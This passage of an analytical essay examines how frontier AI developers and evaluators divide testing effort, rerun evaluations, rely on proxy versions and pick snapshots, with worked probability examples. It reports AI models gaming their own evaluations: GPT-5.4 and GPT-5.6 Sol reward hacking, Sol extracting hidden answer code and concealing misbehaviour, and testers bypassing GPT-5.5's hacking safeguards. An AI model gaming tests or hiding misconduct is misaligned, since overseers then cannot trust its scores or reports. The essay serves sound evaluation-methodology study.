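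This is a serious objection to the idea that more transparency always makes products safer, but it holds only if the company is willing to act on proof of danger. If the company doesn't care about safety at all, secrecy doesn't help the regulator. The argument also assumes that the company can choose to stop testing, so a rule requiring a fixed amount of testing in the open would remove the problem.

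In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2023), the company also designs the test. When testing often produces no evidence, the company does best with a simple pass/fail test, and it can pretend that it got no result. A pass mark hides how close a model came to it, but it is not a sign of manipulation, because developers have good reasons of their own to set one.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as such models predict. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant tried to influence another by choosing which pieces of genuine evidence to show from a larger pool. The theory's main qualitative predictions held.

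### What carries over to AI laboratories

None of these experiments studied AI evaluators. Gesiarz and colleagues recruited their players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A professional evaluator has more training, more time and much more to lose from a mistake. The experiments make it plausible that evaluators check unwelcome results harder, but they can't establish how often evaluators do this or how much it affects their conclusions.

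The economic models don't fit exactly either, because an AI developer mostly approves its own launches. It still has to persuade customers, governments and its own staff that a model is safe enough, so it has a reason to select evidence. Within the developer, the evaluation team corresponds to the company in Herresthal's model, and the executives correspond to the regulator. But safety staff may well be more cautious than executives, which reverses the conflict. In the main version of Herresthal's model, a tester who is more cautious than the decision maker has no strategic reason to stop early, and private testing then loses its advantage for both sides. This suggests that it matters whether the safety team or the people who want to launch decide when to stop testing.

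Professional norms should reduce the bias, but they may not prevent it. MacCoun (1998) describes two norms of science identified by the sociologist Robert Merton: disinterestedness, meaning that investigators should put their own biases aside, and organised scepticism, meaning that the scientific community should examine new claims critically. In a company where models have always passed, "this model is dangerous" sounds like a new claim and "this model is fine" like the normal state of affairs. Conscientious staff could then apply the scepticism they learned as scientists and still examine the bad news much harder.

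Teams can test welcome and unwelcome results more evenly because their members want different things. An engineer may hope for a launch while a biosecurity specialist hopes to find a danger that everyone else has missed, and each will look for mistakes that the other would ignore. This works less well if everyone has the same deadline. But a large team is also better at finding explanations for an unwelcome score, since more of its members know how the software can break.

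Review by a separate team, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, is probably a stronger protection, but only if the reviewers can see what the testers did not check. Suppose a team investigates ten high scores, finds bugs behind three of them and never looks into ten low scores. A reviewer who reads only the three bug reports will find nothing wrong. To notice the uneven checking, the reviewer would have to ask how many low scores the team investigated.

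Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 resembles the saliva test in this respect. The company reported following up only the five worrying answers. A record of such follow-ups can show that checking was uneven, but not why.

### When danger is good for business

The unwelcome result so far has been evidence that a model is dangerous, but some critics think AI companies have an incentive to welcome such evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026) in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared its approach to selling bomb shelters.

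Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. OpenAI itself delayed a model over hacking concerns four months later. But the incentive he described is real. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's power. A bank that reads about a model too good at hacking for general release may well want access before attackers get it.

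Anthropic's launch plan is compatible with both explanations. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company gave partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws in important software, and donated another $4 million to open-source security. It gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, which is an expensive way to advertise, but it also gave some of the largest possible customers access to that model.

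On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) complains that the name Mythos encourages people to accept Anthropic's story without verifying it. But outsiders did verify part of the story. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. Still, a government body found a serious capability, so the finding can't be attributed to Anthropic's marketing.

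Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues more broadly against the cynical view. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and researchers outside the industry share their concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

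These are good arguments against a deliberate plot but weaker ones against motivated reasoning, which affects sincere people too. Someone who has warned about dangerous AI for twenty years might be a little quick to accept a test result that confirms the warning. Alexander's evidence also concerns the risks of AI in general, and a company can be right about those while overstating what one of its models can do.

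A developer can face both incentives in the same launch because they apply to different results. An impressive hacking score can help sales, but one that crosses a threshold can bring delays and expensive safeguards. The developer therefore benefits most from finding that its model is extremely capable and its existing protections are good enough. It has much less to gain from an alarming result on a behaviour test, since few customers want a model that lies about its work, and almost nothing to gain from showing that attackers can easily defeat its safeguards. Exaggeration is most plausible for capabilities that customers would pay for, such as hacking.

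A team in a hurry to launch would recheck a model's high scores, while a team that wanted the model to seem dangerous would recheck its low ones. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for and found errors that could have made the model appear less capable than it was. A company trying to get past its own safety tests would do the opposite. But a careful company would look for such errors too, so the search lends very little support to Altman's accusation.

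## How testing effort is divided

Before a team has any results to recheck, it has to decide how to divide its time and computing among risk areas, model versions, safeguard settings and elicitation methods. It can't test every combination thoroughly. Suppose a developer has four risk areas, three versions, three safeguard settings and four elicitation methods, which make 144 combinations. If the team can run 900 attempts, split evenly, each combination gets about six. Six attempts have about a 3% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 200 attempts.

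### The chance of finding a failure

The calculation for a one-in-1,000 behaviour works for any failure rate *p*. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the chance that every attempt comes back clean.

Suppose a team has 900 attempts to divide among three areas. In the new area, the model fails once in 200 attempts. In each of the two familiar areas, it fails once in 50. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure under three ways of dividing the attempts.

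| Attempts (familiar, familiar, new) | Each familiar area | New area |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 99.8% | 78% |
| 420, 420, 60 | 99.98% | 26% |
| 150, 150, 600 | 95% | 95% |

Moving 240 attempts out of the new area cuts the chance of discovery there from 78% to 26%. It raises the chance in each familiar area by about a fifth of a percentage point, because the extra attempts mostly find what the team has already found. The last split has the best chance of finding all three failures, but no team could choose it with confidence, because a team learns the failure rates only by testing and knows least about the new area.

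A clean result from 60 attempts also proves little, because a model that fails on average once in every 20 attempts would still pass all 60 about 5% of the time. A model that fails once in 100 would pass 300 attempts about as often.

These figures are too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the team writes 30 prompts and runs each ten times, and one prompt in 200 makes the model fail every time. The 300 runs then count as only 30 independent attempts, and the chance of finding a failure falls from 78% to 14%.

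OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example from a capability test, where the dangerous event is a success but the same formula applies. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, had failed all 16 attempts at an exercise that required it to gain greater control over a small simulated network. When OpenAI raised the number of attempts to 30, the system succeeded once, and OpenAI attributed the higher score to the extra attempts. If the true success rate was 1 in 30, the system had a 58% chance of failing all of the original 16 attempts. OpenAI rated the exercise as light and did not treat solving it as a sign of significant risk, so the earlier miss probably had no effect.

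### How familiar tests crowd out new ones

A team can give a new risk only 60 attempts out of 900 without anyone deciding to avoid it. Suppose the team already has software for the two familiar areas and can start 840 attempts in an afternoon. For the new area, someone has to write the scenarios, build the tools the model will use and work out how to grade the answers. If this takes until the day before the deadline, there may be time for only 60 attempts, even though the staff may have spent most of their working hours on the new risk.

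Familiar tests allow comparison with earlier models, and the team has had time to find the bugs in them. But they become less informative as models improve. By GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, and the company conceded that the test no longer gave a useful signal. It still published the scores, next to those from a harder set. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported most of its automated AI research tests only "for completeness" and expected to drop them. The company's hacking tests had also become too easy for the model, and staff saw signs of abilities that those tests did not measure.

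An old automated test may take little effort to rerun, so these examples don't prove that either company neglected a new risk. Both were working on replacements. OpenAI expanded its simulated network attacks from two scenarios to five for GPT-5, and Anthropic said it was prioritizing harder hacking tests. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before it had those tests, and relied in the meantime on outside assessments, reports of real attacks and its staff's attempts at hacking with the model.

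Ready-made tools also favour tasks that a computer can run and grade by itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for adding a few long, realistic tasks in which a person can step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a broken server. Such help is impractical for hundreds of tasks, so a team that judges its coverage by the number of attempts will tend to prefer automated tests.

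The number of attempts can be misleading on its own because elicitation changes *p*, the chance that each attempt produces a dangerous result. Suppose better tools and prompts raise *p* from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Sixty attempts then have a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous result, which is higher than the chance from 300 attempts with the weaker setup.

### More effort, higher scores

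The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Raising a model's budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even the higher scores were lower bounds on the models' hacking ability.

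AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps explain the size of the effect by comparing the tokens AI systems needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks need millions, and week-long tasks need billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's ranges would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

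The token budget also changed AISI's estimate of how long a task the best models could handle. With 2.5 million tokens per task, they had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours; with 50 million, the task length rose to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, and AISI reports that Irregular, a security firm, saw a similar pattern in its own tests. So a developer that gives every new model the same budget as the last one will underestimate its newest models most.

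More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model in AISI's study levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Extra effort can even lower a score, so the most expensive setting doesn't always show a model at its most capable. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% on Anthropic's "high" setting and 59.5% on "max".

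The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. An experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's speedup on the machine-learning code task, which Anthropic took as a sign that its current tools were limiting performance more than the model itself. Anthropic compared the best result from each scaffold, so one lucky run may account for part of the gap.

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, offers a cleaner comparison. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on it and got 57.5% with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. That 7.2-point gap is larger than the 5.6 points between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found much larger differences on some tasks between elicitation methods than between versions of a model.

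Few developers describe their elicitation in much detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers' reports on models released by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation methods, though OpenAI did not specify which tests had used each one. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but those five may have done elicitation without reporting it.

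### With and without safeguards

Testers also have to divide their effort between a model with its safeguards and a model without them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, gave GPT-5's main reasoning model a set of long biology tasks. The version with safeguards refused every prompt, which gave good evidence about the safeguards but none about the model's ability. A "helpful-only" version without the safeguards did the tasks and substantially outperformed experienced people on some of them.

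Capability tests may need to cover more than the helpful-only version. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, that version scored 42.9%, while the version with safety training scored 53.7%. The two snapshots were about two weeks apart, so removing refusals may not have caused the difference. Still, a team that had tested only the helpful-only version would have reported the lower score.

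The results of safeguard tests also depend on how much effort testers put in. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They also built a custom scaffold that reused the method from one request to the next. A few hours of testing with known methods might not have exposed this weakness. SecureBio, which had a week with two snapshots of GPT-5.5, focused on biological ability and did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

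### Tests carried over from another version

Developers save the most effort when they skip the tests on one version of a model and rely on results from a similar one. OpenAI did this with o1, a reasoning model it launched on 5 December 2024. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published the same day, warned only that exact figures for the version in use might "vary slightly".

Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) added a note to the online version of the card explaining that it had tested the released model for disallowed content, but that the outside red teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities had used a near-final snapshot. The company judged that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same and later training had only incrementally improved how it followed instructions and formats.

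The omission had already caused confusion. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi complained that the card largely described a different model from the one people were using. He was right about the dangerous-capability tests. He quoted an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that they had used an earlier snapshot that "does not follow instructions as well". But he overstated the problem, since OpenAI's later explanation shows that some of the tests he dismissed had used the released version.

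A model that doesn't follow instructions, and so misuses its tools or submits an answer in the wrong format, will fail a task it could otherwise do. METR also tested o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. The improvements OpenAI called incremental could therefore have raised o1's scores on the tests OpenAI did not repeat. There is no evidence that the improvements would have changed o1's risk ratings.

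OpenAI was more open about its next reasoning model. The *o3-mini system card* specifies that the company used a near-final snapshot for red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the final model for everything else.

### The dispute over Pro versions

A harder case is a version that runs the same model with more computing power. GPT-5 had a Pro setting, which worked on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI called its safety results for the standard setting "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests on Pro, except in biology, where the standard setting was already close to a threshold and more computing power might raise the score.

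The practice attracted more criticism in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together but published a system card only for Thinking. Some researchers complained that the company had released one of the world's most capable models without publishing any safety test results. They softened the complaint after learning that Pro was probably the same model with more compute, and that OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since o3-pro. But they still wanted separate results for Pro, because people use the whole system, not just the model. They did not know whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately.

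The next release provided evidence for both sides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the standard setting's results as "generally" good proxies for Pro's, with separate tests where extra computing could affect the risk. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. The gain from using Pro was about five times the gain from the new model. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, just above the experts' 80%, while the standard setting scored below them when OpenAI excluded refusals.

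Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. The company was already applying its High safeguards for biology, and on the biochemistry test it had decided in advance to investigate further only if it saw a jump of 30%. But the results show that the gap between a variant and the standard version can be larger than the gap between one generation of models and the next.

There is still a good argument for using the standard model as a proxy for Pro. If Pro writes several answers and picks one, it can be right only when at least one of those answers is right, and the standard model's tests may already measure how often that happens. In its hacking challenges for GPT-5, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, which is equivalent to a perfect judge choosing among 12 answers. If Pro chooses from 12 or fewer, it should do no better. The argument fails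 if Pro can combine good parts of several answers, or if the original test allowed only one attempt.

A developer can check a proxy by giving both versions the same sample of tasks. The tasks should be those most likely to reveal a difference, such as long ones that need tools, and the team should decide beforehand how big a gap would require a full retest. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. If each version answers 100 separate questions and gets about 60% right, chance alone will often produce a gap of seven points, about the size of Pro's advantage in biochemistry. With 1,000 questions each, a typical chance gap is about two points. Using the same questions for both versions reduces chance differences further.

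A check like this is worth doing even when the versions share a name. AISI tested a later snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and found that it completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck, but the later snapshot also completed a second range in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

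Testers have started to close some of these gaps. SecureBio planned to rerun its GPT-5.5 tests on the released model because it had tested slightly different snapshots. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate system card addenda for updated versions of its GPT-6 models.

Some developers judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with a different model. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low partly because the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Mythos Preview, and it later used similar reasoning for Opus 5. EU rules contain a related exemption for models similar to ones already found safe. But a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at one dangerous task. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than the full-sized gpt-5-thinking. With hints, it was the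 first OpenAI model to break into a simulated online shop.

### When an uneven split is right

Giving every risk the same number of attempts would waste many of them, because some failures would do far more harm than others and the team has already learned most of what it can from some tests. OpenAI, for example, gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. It then uses the biological results as indicators for both, which is less justified than the prioritization itself, since a model might improve at chemistry without improving at biology.

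The formula can be used as a rough check on how attempts are divided. One more attempt in an area raises the chance of discovery by p(1 − p)ⁿ. When the new area has 60 attempts and each familiar area has 420, another attempt adds 0.37 percentage points in the new area but only about 0.0004 percentage points in a familiar one. Spending the next attempt on a familiar area is therefore justified only if a failure there would be about 900 times as harmful. The difference could be that large if the new risk is trivial and the familiar one is a pandemic, but a team that relies on such a difference should be able to state it.

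Developers commonly test in two stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of starting with preliminary tests and moving to in-depth ones, with fine-tuning and tools, only if the first round cannot rule out a dangerous ability. This avoids in-depth testing of models that are plainly weak, but it also means that testing can end before the strongest elicitation is tried. If the preliminary tests miss 30% of dangerous models, the whole process will miss at least 30%, however good the second stage is.

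Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a team divided its testing effort by risk or by convenience. OpenAI's playbook recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for errors. Those details would help a reader judge any single test, but the reader still would not know which tests the team left out or how it divided its effort among the rest.

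To show how it divided its testing effort, a developer would need to record its ranking of the risks, with reasons, before testing began, and then the attempts, tokens and working hours that each risk received. It would also need to list the versions and settings it skipped, give the evidence for relying on a proxy, and date any later changes. If a new risk area ranked first but received only 60 attempts, readers would need to know why. The developer might have limited testing because a pilot study found that the failure would do little harm, which is a decision about risk. An unfinished simulator would also be an honest reason, but it would mean that the split depended on which tools were available.

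## Rerunning evaluations after a bad result

A team sometimes has to rerun an evaluation because the test itself failed or the developer has since changed the model. But each rerun is also another chance to get the result the team hoped for, so a team that reruns only the tests that gave bad results will end up with too many good results.

### Good reasons to run a test again

Broken tasks are common. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to treat task faults as a standard risk, including wrong answers in the scoring key, ambiguous prompts, missing files and unreliable services. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each software task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These take a day in theory, but the process, including review, usually takes at least one or two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need repair.

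Refusals are another good reason to rerun an evaluation, because they can hide what a model knows. Poor prompts can also justify a rerun. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied the tasks the model had failed and developed new prompts to address the failures.

Most of these faults make a model look safer by lowering its score on a capability test, so a team looking for them would rerun many tests with low scores. If nearly all of its capability reruns follow high scores, the team is probably choosing them by the result rather than by the likelihood of a fault.

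Clear public records of a rerun are rare, but METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, contains one of the best. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that the snapshot METR was testing was the final one. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that snapshot and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. All the results METR published date from after the warning, except those labelled as coming from an earlier snapshot. OpenAI gave the warning two days before METR sent it a draft report, which makes it less likely that a bad score prompted the rerun. METR did not publish the results it replaced, so outsiders can't tell whether the bug had raised or lowered them.

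System cards also contain a few examples of reruns. OpenAI in effect reran a reassuring result when it gave ChatGPT agent more attempts at the simulated network exercise.

### Three chances to pass

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing one run of a noisy test. If the runs are independent and the team stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass within *k* runs is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

Suppose a test catches an unsafe model four times out of five. If the runs are independent and the team accepts any passing result, the chance of clearing the model is 49% with up to three runs and 67% with up to five.

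The problem is how the runs are used, not how many there are. The table shows the chance of a false pass under three rules for using the same runs. The middle column assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve.

| Runs | Any one run passes | The average passes | Every run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 3% | 0.03% |

Requiring every run to pass is the strictest rule, but it often fails safe models. A safe model that passes 90% of single runs would pass all five only 59% of the time, while its average would pass more than 99% of the time. Averaging is therefore usually the better rule when the test measures a rate, such as how often a model lies. It is a poor rule when the test is meant to show whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because one genuine success shows that it can, even if every other run fails.

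Leaving out the earlier runs can also reverse the meaning of the evidence. With the same two models, two fails followed by a pass are about 14 times as likely to come from the unsafe one, which is fairly strong evidence of danger. If a team publishes only the third run, readers see a single pass, which is 4.5 times as likely to come from the safe one.

If the first run had a real fault, such as a crash, discarding it and starting again leaves the chance of a false pass at 20%, provided the team would also have discarded a passing run with the same fault. Suppose 30% of runs contain a small fault that doesn't affect the score, and the team looks for faults only after a fail. If it allows itself one rerun whenever it finds one, the chance of a false pass rises to about 25%. The team has reported its faults truthfully and followed a rule that sounds sensible, but it has given only failing runs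 a second chance. The people in the saliva experiment did much the same when they retested after bad news, and drug manufacturers work under retest rules meant to prevent it.

In practice, reruns are rarely independent, so the problem is smaller than the formula suggests. A model far over the limit will keep failing if the questions and settings stay the same. Reruns do the most harm when the score is close enough to the limit for chance to change the result.

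### Checking only the alarms

A team can also bias its results without rerunning any evaluations, by looking for mistakes only in the results it dislikes. Suppose a team completes 100 evaluations, half of which should raise an alarm, and a tenth of each half give the wrong result. The team then has 45 correct alarms, 5 false alarms, 45 correct passes and 5 false passes.

If the team checks all 50 alarms and finds every mistake, it removes the five false alarms but leaves the five false passes. This raises the share of correct results from 90% to 95% but makes the overall picture too reassuring. Before the check, the two kinds of error cancelled out, so the team had the correct total of 50 alarms. Removing only the false alarms lowers that total to 45.

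With the same amount of work, the team could have checked 25 alarms and 25 passes, chosen at random. On average, it would still have found five mistakes, leaving 2.5 false alarms and 2.5 false passes uncorrected. If a false pass does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in a test for catastrophic risk, the team would do even better to check mostly passes. Starting with the alarms makes the most sense when true alarms are very rare, as in screening for a rare disease.

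The GPT-5.5 system card shows how natural it can look to check only the bad results. OpenAI scored the model on how well it avoided disallowed content in difficult conversations. Its score for hateful content was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The company left the original score in the table and added a note with this explanation.

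That is a good way to handle a suspected error, but OpenAI describes no similar investigation of the scores that improved, such as harassment, which rose from 0.790 to 0.822. A grader that misjudges translations may also make mistakes that favour the model. A full correction would also require rescoring the earlier models, since their scores come from the same test.

OpenAI did not explain away every poor result. The extremism score fell as much as the hate score, from 1.000 to 0.925, but has no such note, though the company describes most of the declines as statistically insignificant. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI suggests that an apparent rise in made-up facts may be partly a false alarm caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations, and promises to investigate further. Both explanations are plausible. They show that OpenAI examined some unwelcome results closely,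 but not that it got them wrong or that the release depended on them.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon. A model with a six-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person six hours. GPT-5.4's first results implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or scoring. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI.

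The correction was justified, because a model that finds a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the correction more than halved a measure of a potentially dangerous ability, so it matters whether METR looked as hard for mistakes that made the score too low.

METR's standard procedure includes a search for spurious failures. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks and fixes the causes of any spurious failures it finds. Afterwards, it checks whether the model ran out of tokens. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.4 correction doesn't include how many failed runs reviewers examined or how many of those failures were spurious, so it doesn't show whether the two searches were equally thorough.

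According to the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. People confirmed cheating in 14, which METR counted as failures. METR staff also read many failed runs from an earlier snapshot of the model and found seven tasks that were unclear or needed tools it didn't have. The table shows METR's time horizon estimate under each combination of choices.

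| | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

METR's headline figure was the lowest of the four because METR included the correction that lowered the score in its main result and reported the one that raised it as a side check. It treated them differently because looking for faulty tasks only among failures is, in its words, "a highly biased procedure", since nobody would notice a faulty task that a model had wrongly passed. METR published all four figures in a table, so readers who disagree with its choice can use a different one. It concluded that none of the four would change its view of the risk.

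By June 2026, the choice of how to count cheating had become much more important. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

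METR's standard rule was to count cheating as failure, so it didn't have to choose a rule after seeing what figure each would produce. But it treated none of the three figures as robust, and instead used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

Counting runs that exploited a loophole as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Although this means rerunning a task after a high score, it is fair because the model could pass or fail without the loophole.

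A team that removes cheating from a capability score should still keep it as evidence of how the model behaves. METR did this with Sol, listing cheating and concealment of misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies. Otherwise the correction would lower the model's capability score and leave out evidence about whether the model can be trusted.

### Choosing among private versions

A developer can also get several chances at a good score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only one. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama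 4 models.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they disclosed this, and they backed up the complaint by running simulations and entering private versions of their own. These tests show that picking the best of several versions can raise a rating, but not how much of Llama 4's rating came from it.

The size of the effect depends on how alike the versions are. Imagine 27 versions that are equally good, each with a score that chance pushes up or down. If the chance errors are independent, the best score will be on average about two standard deviations too high (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error). Now suppose the versions are close relatives. Much of the error is then common to all of them: if the test happens to contain questions that suit this family of models, all 27 scores go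 up together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that part. Only the part of the error that differs between versions can help the winner. If ρ is the correlation between the versions' errors, the average gain is about

2 × √(1 − ρ)

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2 to about 0.6.

Outsiders usually don't know how many hidden versions there are or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore start from a published lead and calculate how many hidden versions there could be, at each level of correlation, before the lead no longer held up. In their examples, 27 correlated versions require the same margin as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

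Yang and Chen also found that similarity is easy to misjudge. In one family of five models, the correlation was about 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 on the average score a leaderboard would use. The average gave equal weight to a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions and a maths test with 1,319. The maths test was much noisier and produced about 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models agreed far less on it. Even a family of near copies can include one quite different version, which gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score. They therefore use the lowest correlation between any two versions rather than the typical one.

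The main weakness of the audited leaderboard was a lack of statistical support for its rankings, rather than hidden selection. Of 394 claims that one model ranked above the next, 391 lacked support even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the other three would lose its support if the developer had tested three or more.

Both papers are about performance rankings, where companies want high scores, so they are not evidence that any developer has picked a snapshot because it scored low on a test for dangerous capabilities. That practice may be uncommon, since developers choose a release candidate largely for its usefulness, and the most useful snapshot may well be among the most dangerous.

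Selection is more likely to affect behaviour tests, because a well-behaved model is both safer and easier to sell. A developer that audits ten snapshots and launches the one that lied least has chosen sensibly. But that snapshot probably had some luck as well as better behaviour, so its score will tend to overstate how well it behaves. Auditing it again with new scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

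Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit how many private versions can be tested at a time, perhaps to three. The ban would suit safety tests too. A limit would be a mistake there as long as developers report what they find, because testing more snapshots gives them more chances to find a danger.

### Reporting the highest danger score

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.6 was to report the highest score from any snapshot on each automated biology test. This uses the same statistical effect for the opposite purpose, since luck makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If a harmless snapshot has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, five independent snapshots have a 67% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

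The rule also removes the incentive to rerun an evaluation in the hope of a better result. If any pass were accepted, each extra run might let the model pass, but when the highest danger score counts, an extra run can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. This gives the developer a reason to test fewer snapshots, so the rule works best if the developer has to set the number of snapshots in advance.

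Taking the highest score gives a cautious and sometimes extreme upper estimate. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered a hypothetical composite system that matched the best result any tested model had achieved on each task. The composite had a time horizon of about ten hours, nearly four times that of Codex-Max alone. METR warned that this was far too high as an estimate of what any system could do in one attempt per task, because the composite used the luckiest model's result on each task. Anthropic's rule is milder because it takes the best snapshot's score on each whole test, but it can still combine scores from different snapshots on different biology tests, producing a set of results that no single model achieved.

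That drawback is acceptable when the aim is to rule out a danger. If even the highest-scoring snapshot is well below the threshold, the released model probably is too. Near the threshold, the rule will produce more false alarms, which will add to the pressure to find something wrong with the highest score. The rule also can't correct a fault that all the snapshots share, such as a broken tool. If the snapshots are nearly identical, ten of them offer little more protection than two, for the same reason that similar versions gain little on a leaderboard.

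The alternative is to report results for the version that people will use. For Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reported results on the final version unless it specified otherwise, although outside testers examined the model's refusals on an early snapshot. Naming one version gives a developer less room to choose the snapshot with the most favourable results, but a refusal or an unlucky run on that version can hide an ability that another snapshot would have shown. A developer could publish both figures. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic also reports results for the final snapshot by default, but it bases its judgement of capability on several snapshots and on trends during training.

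### Testing a safeguard after a repair

When testers break through a safeguard, the developer should fix it and test again. The new tests must include the old attacks, because the fix may not work or a later change may undo it. But the developer designed the fix with those attacks in mind, so blocking them all is very little evidence that the safeguard will block others.

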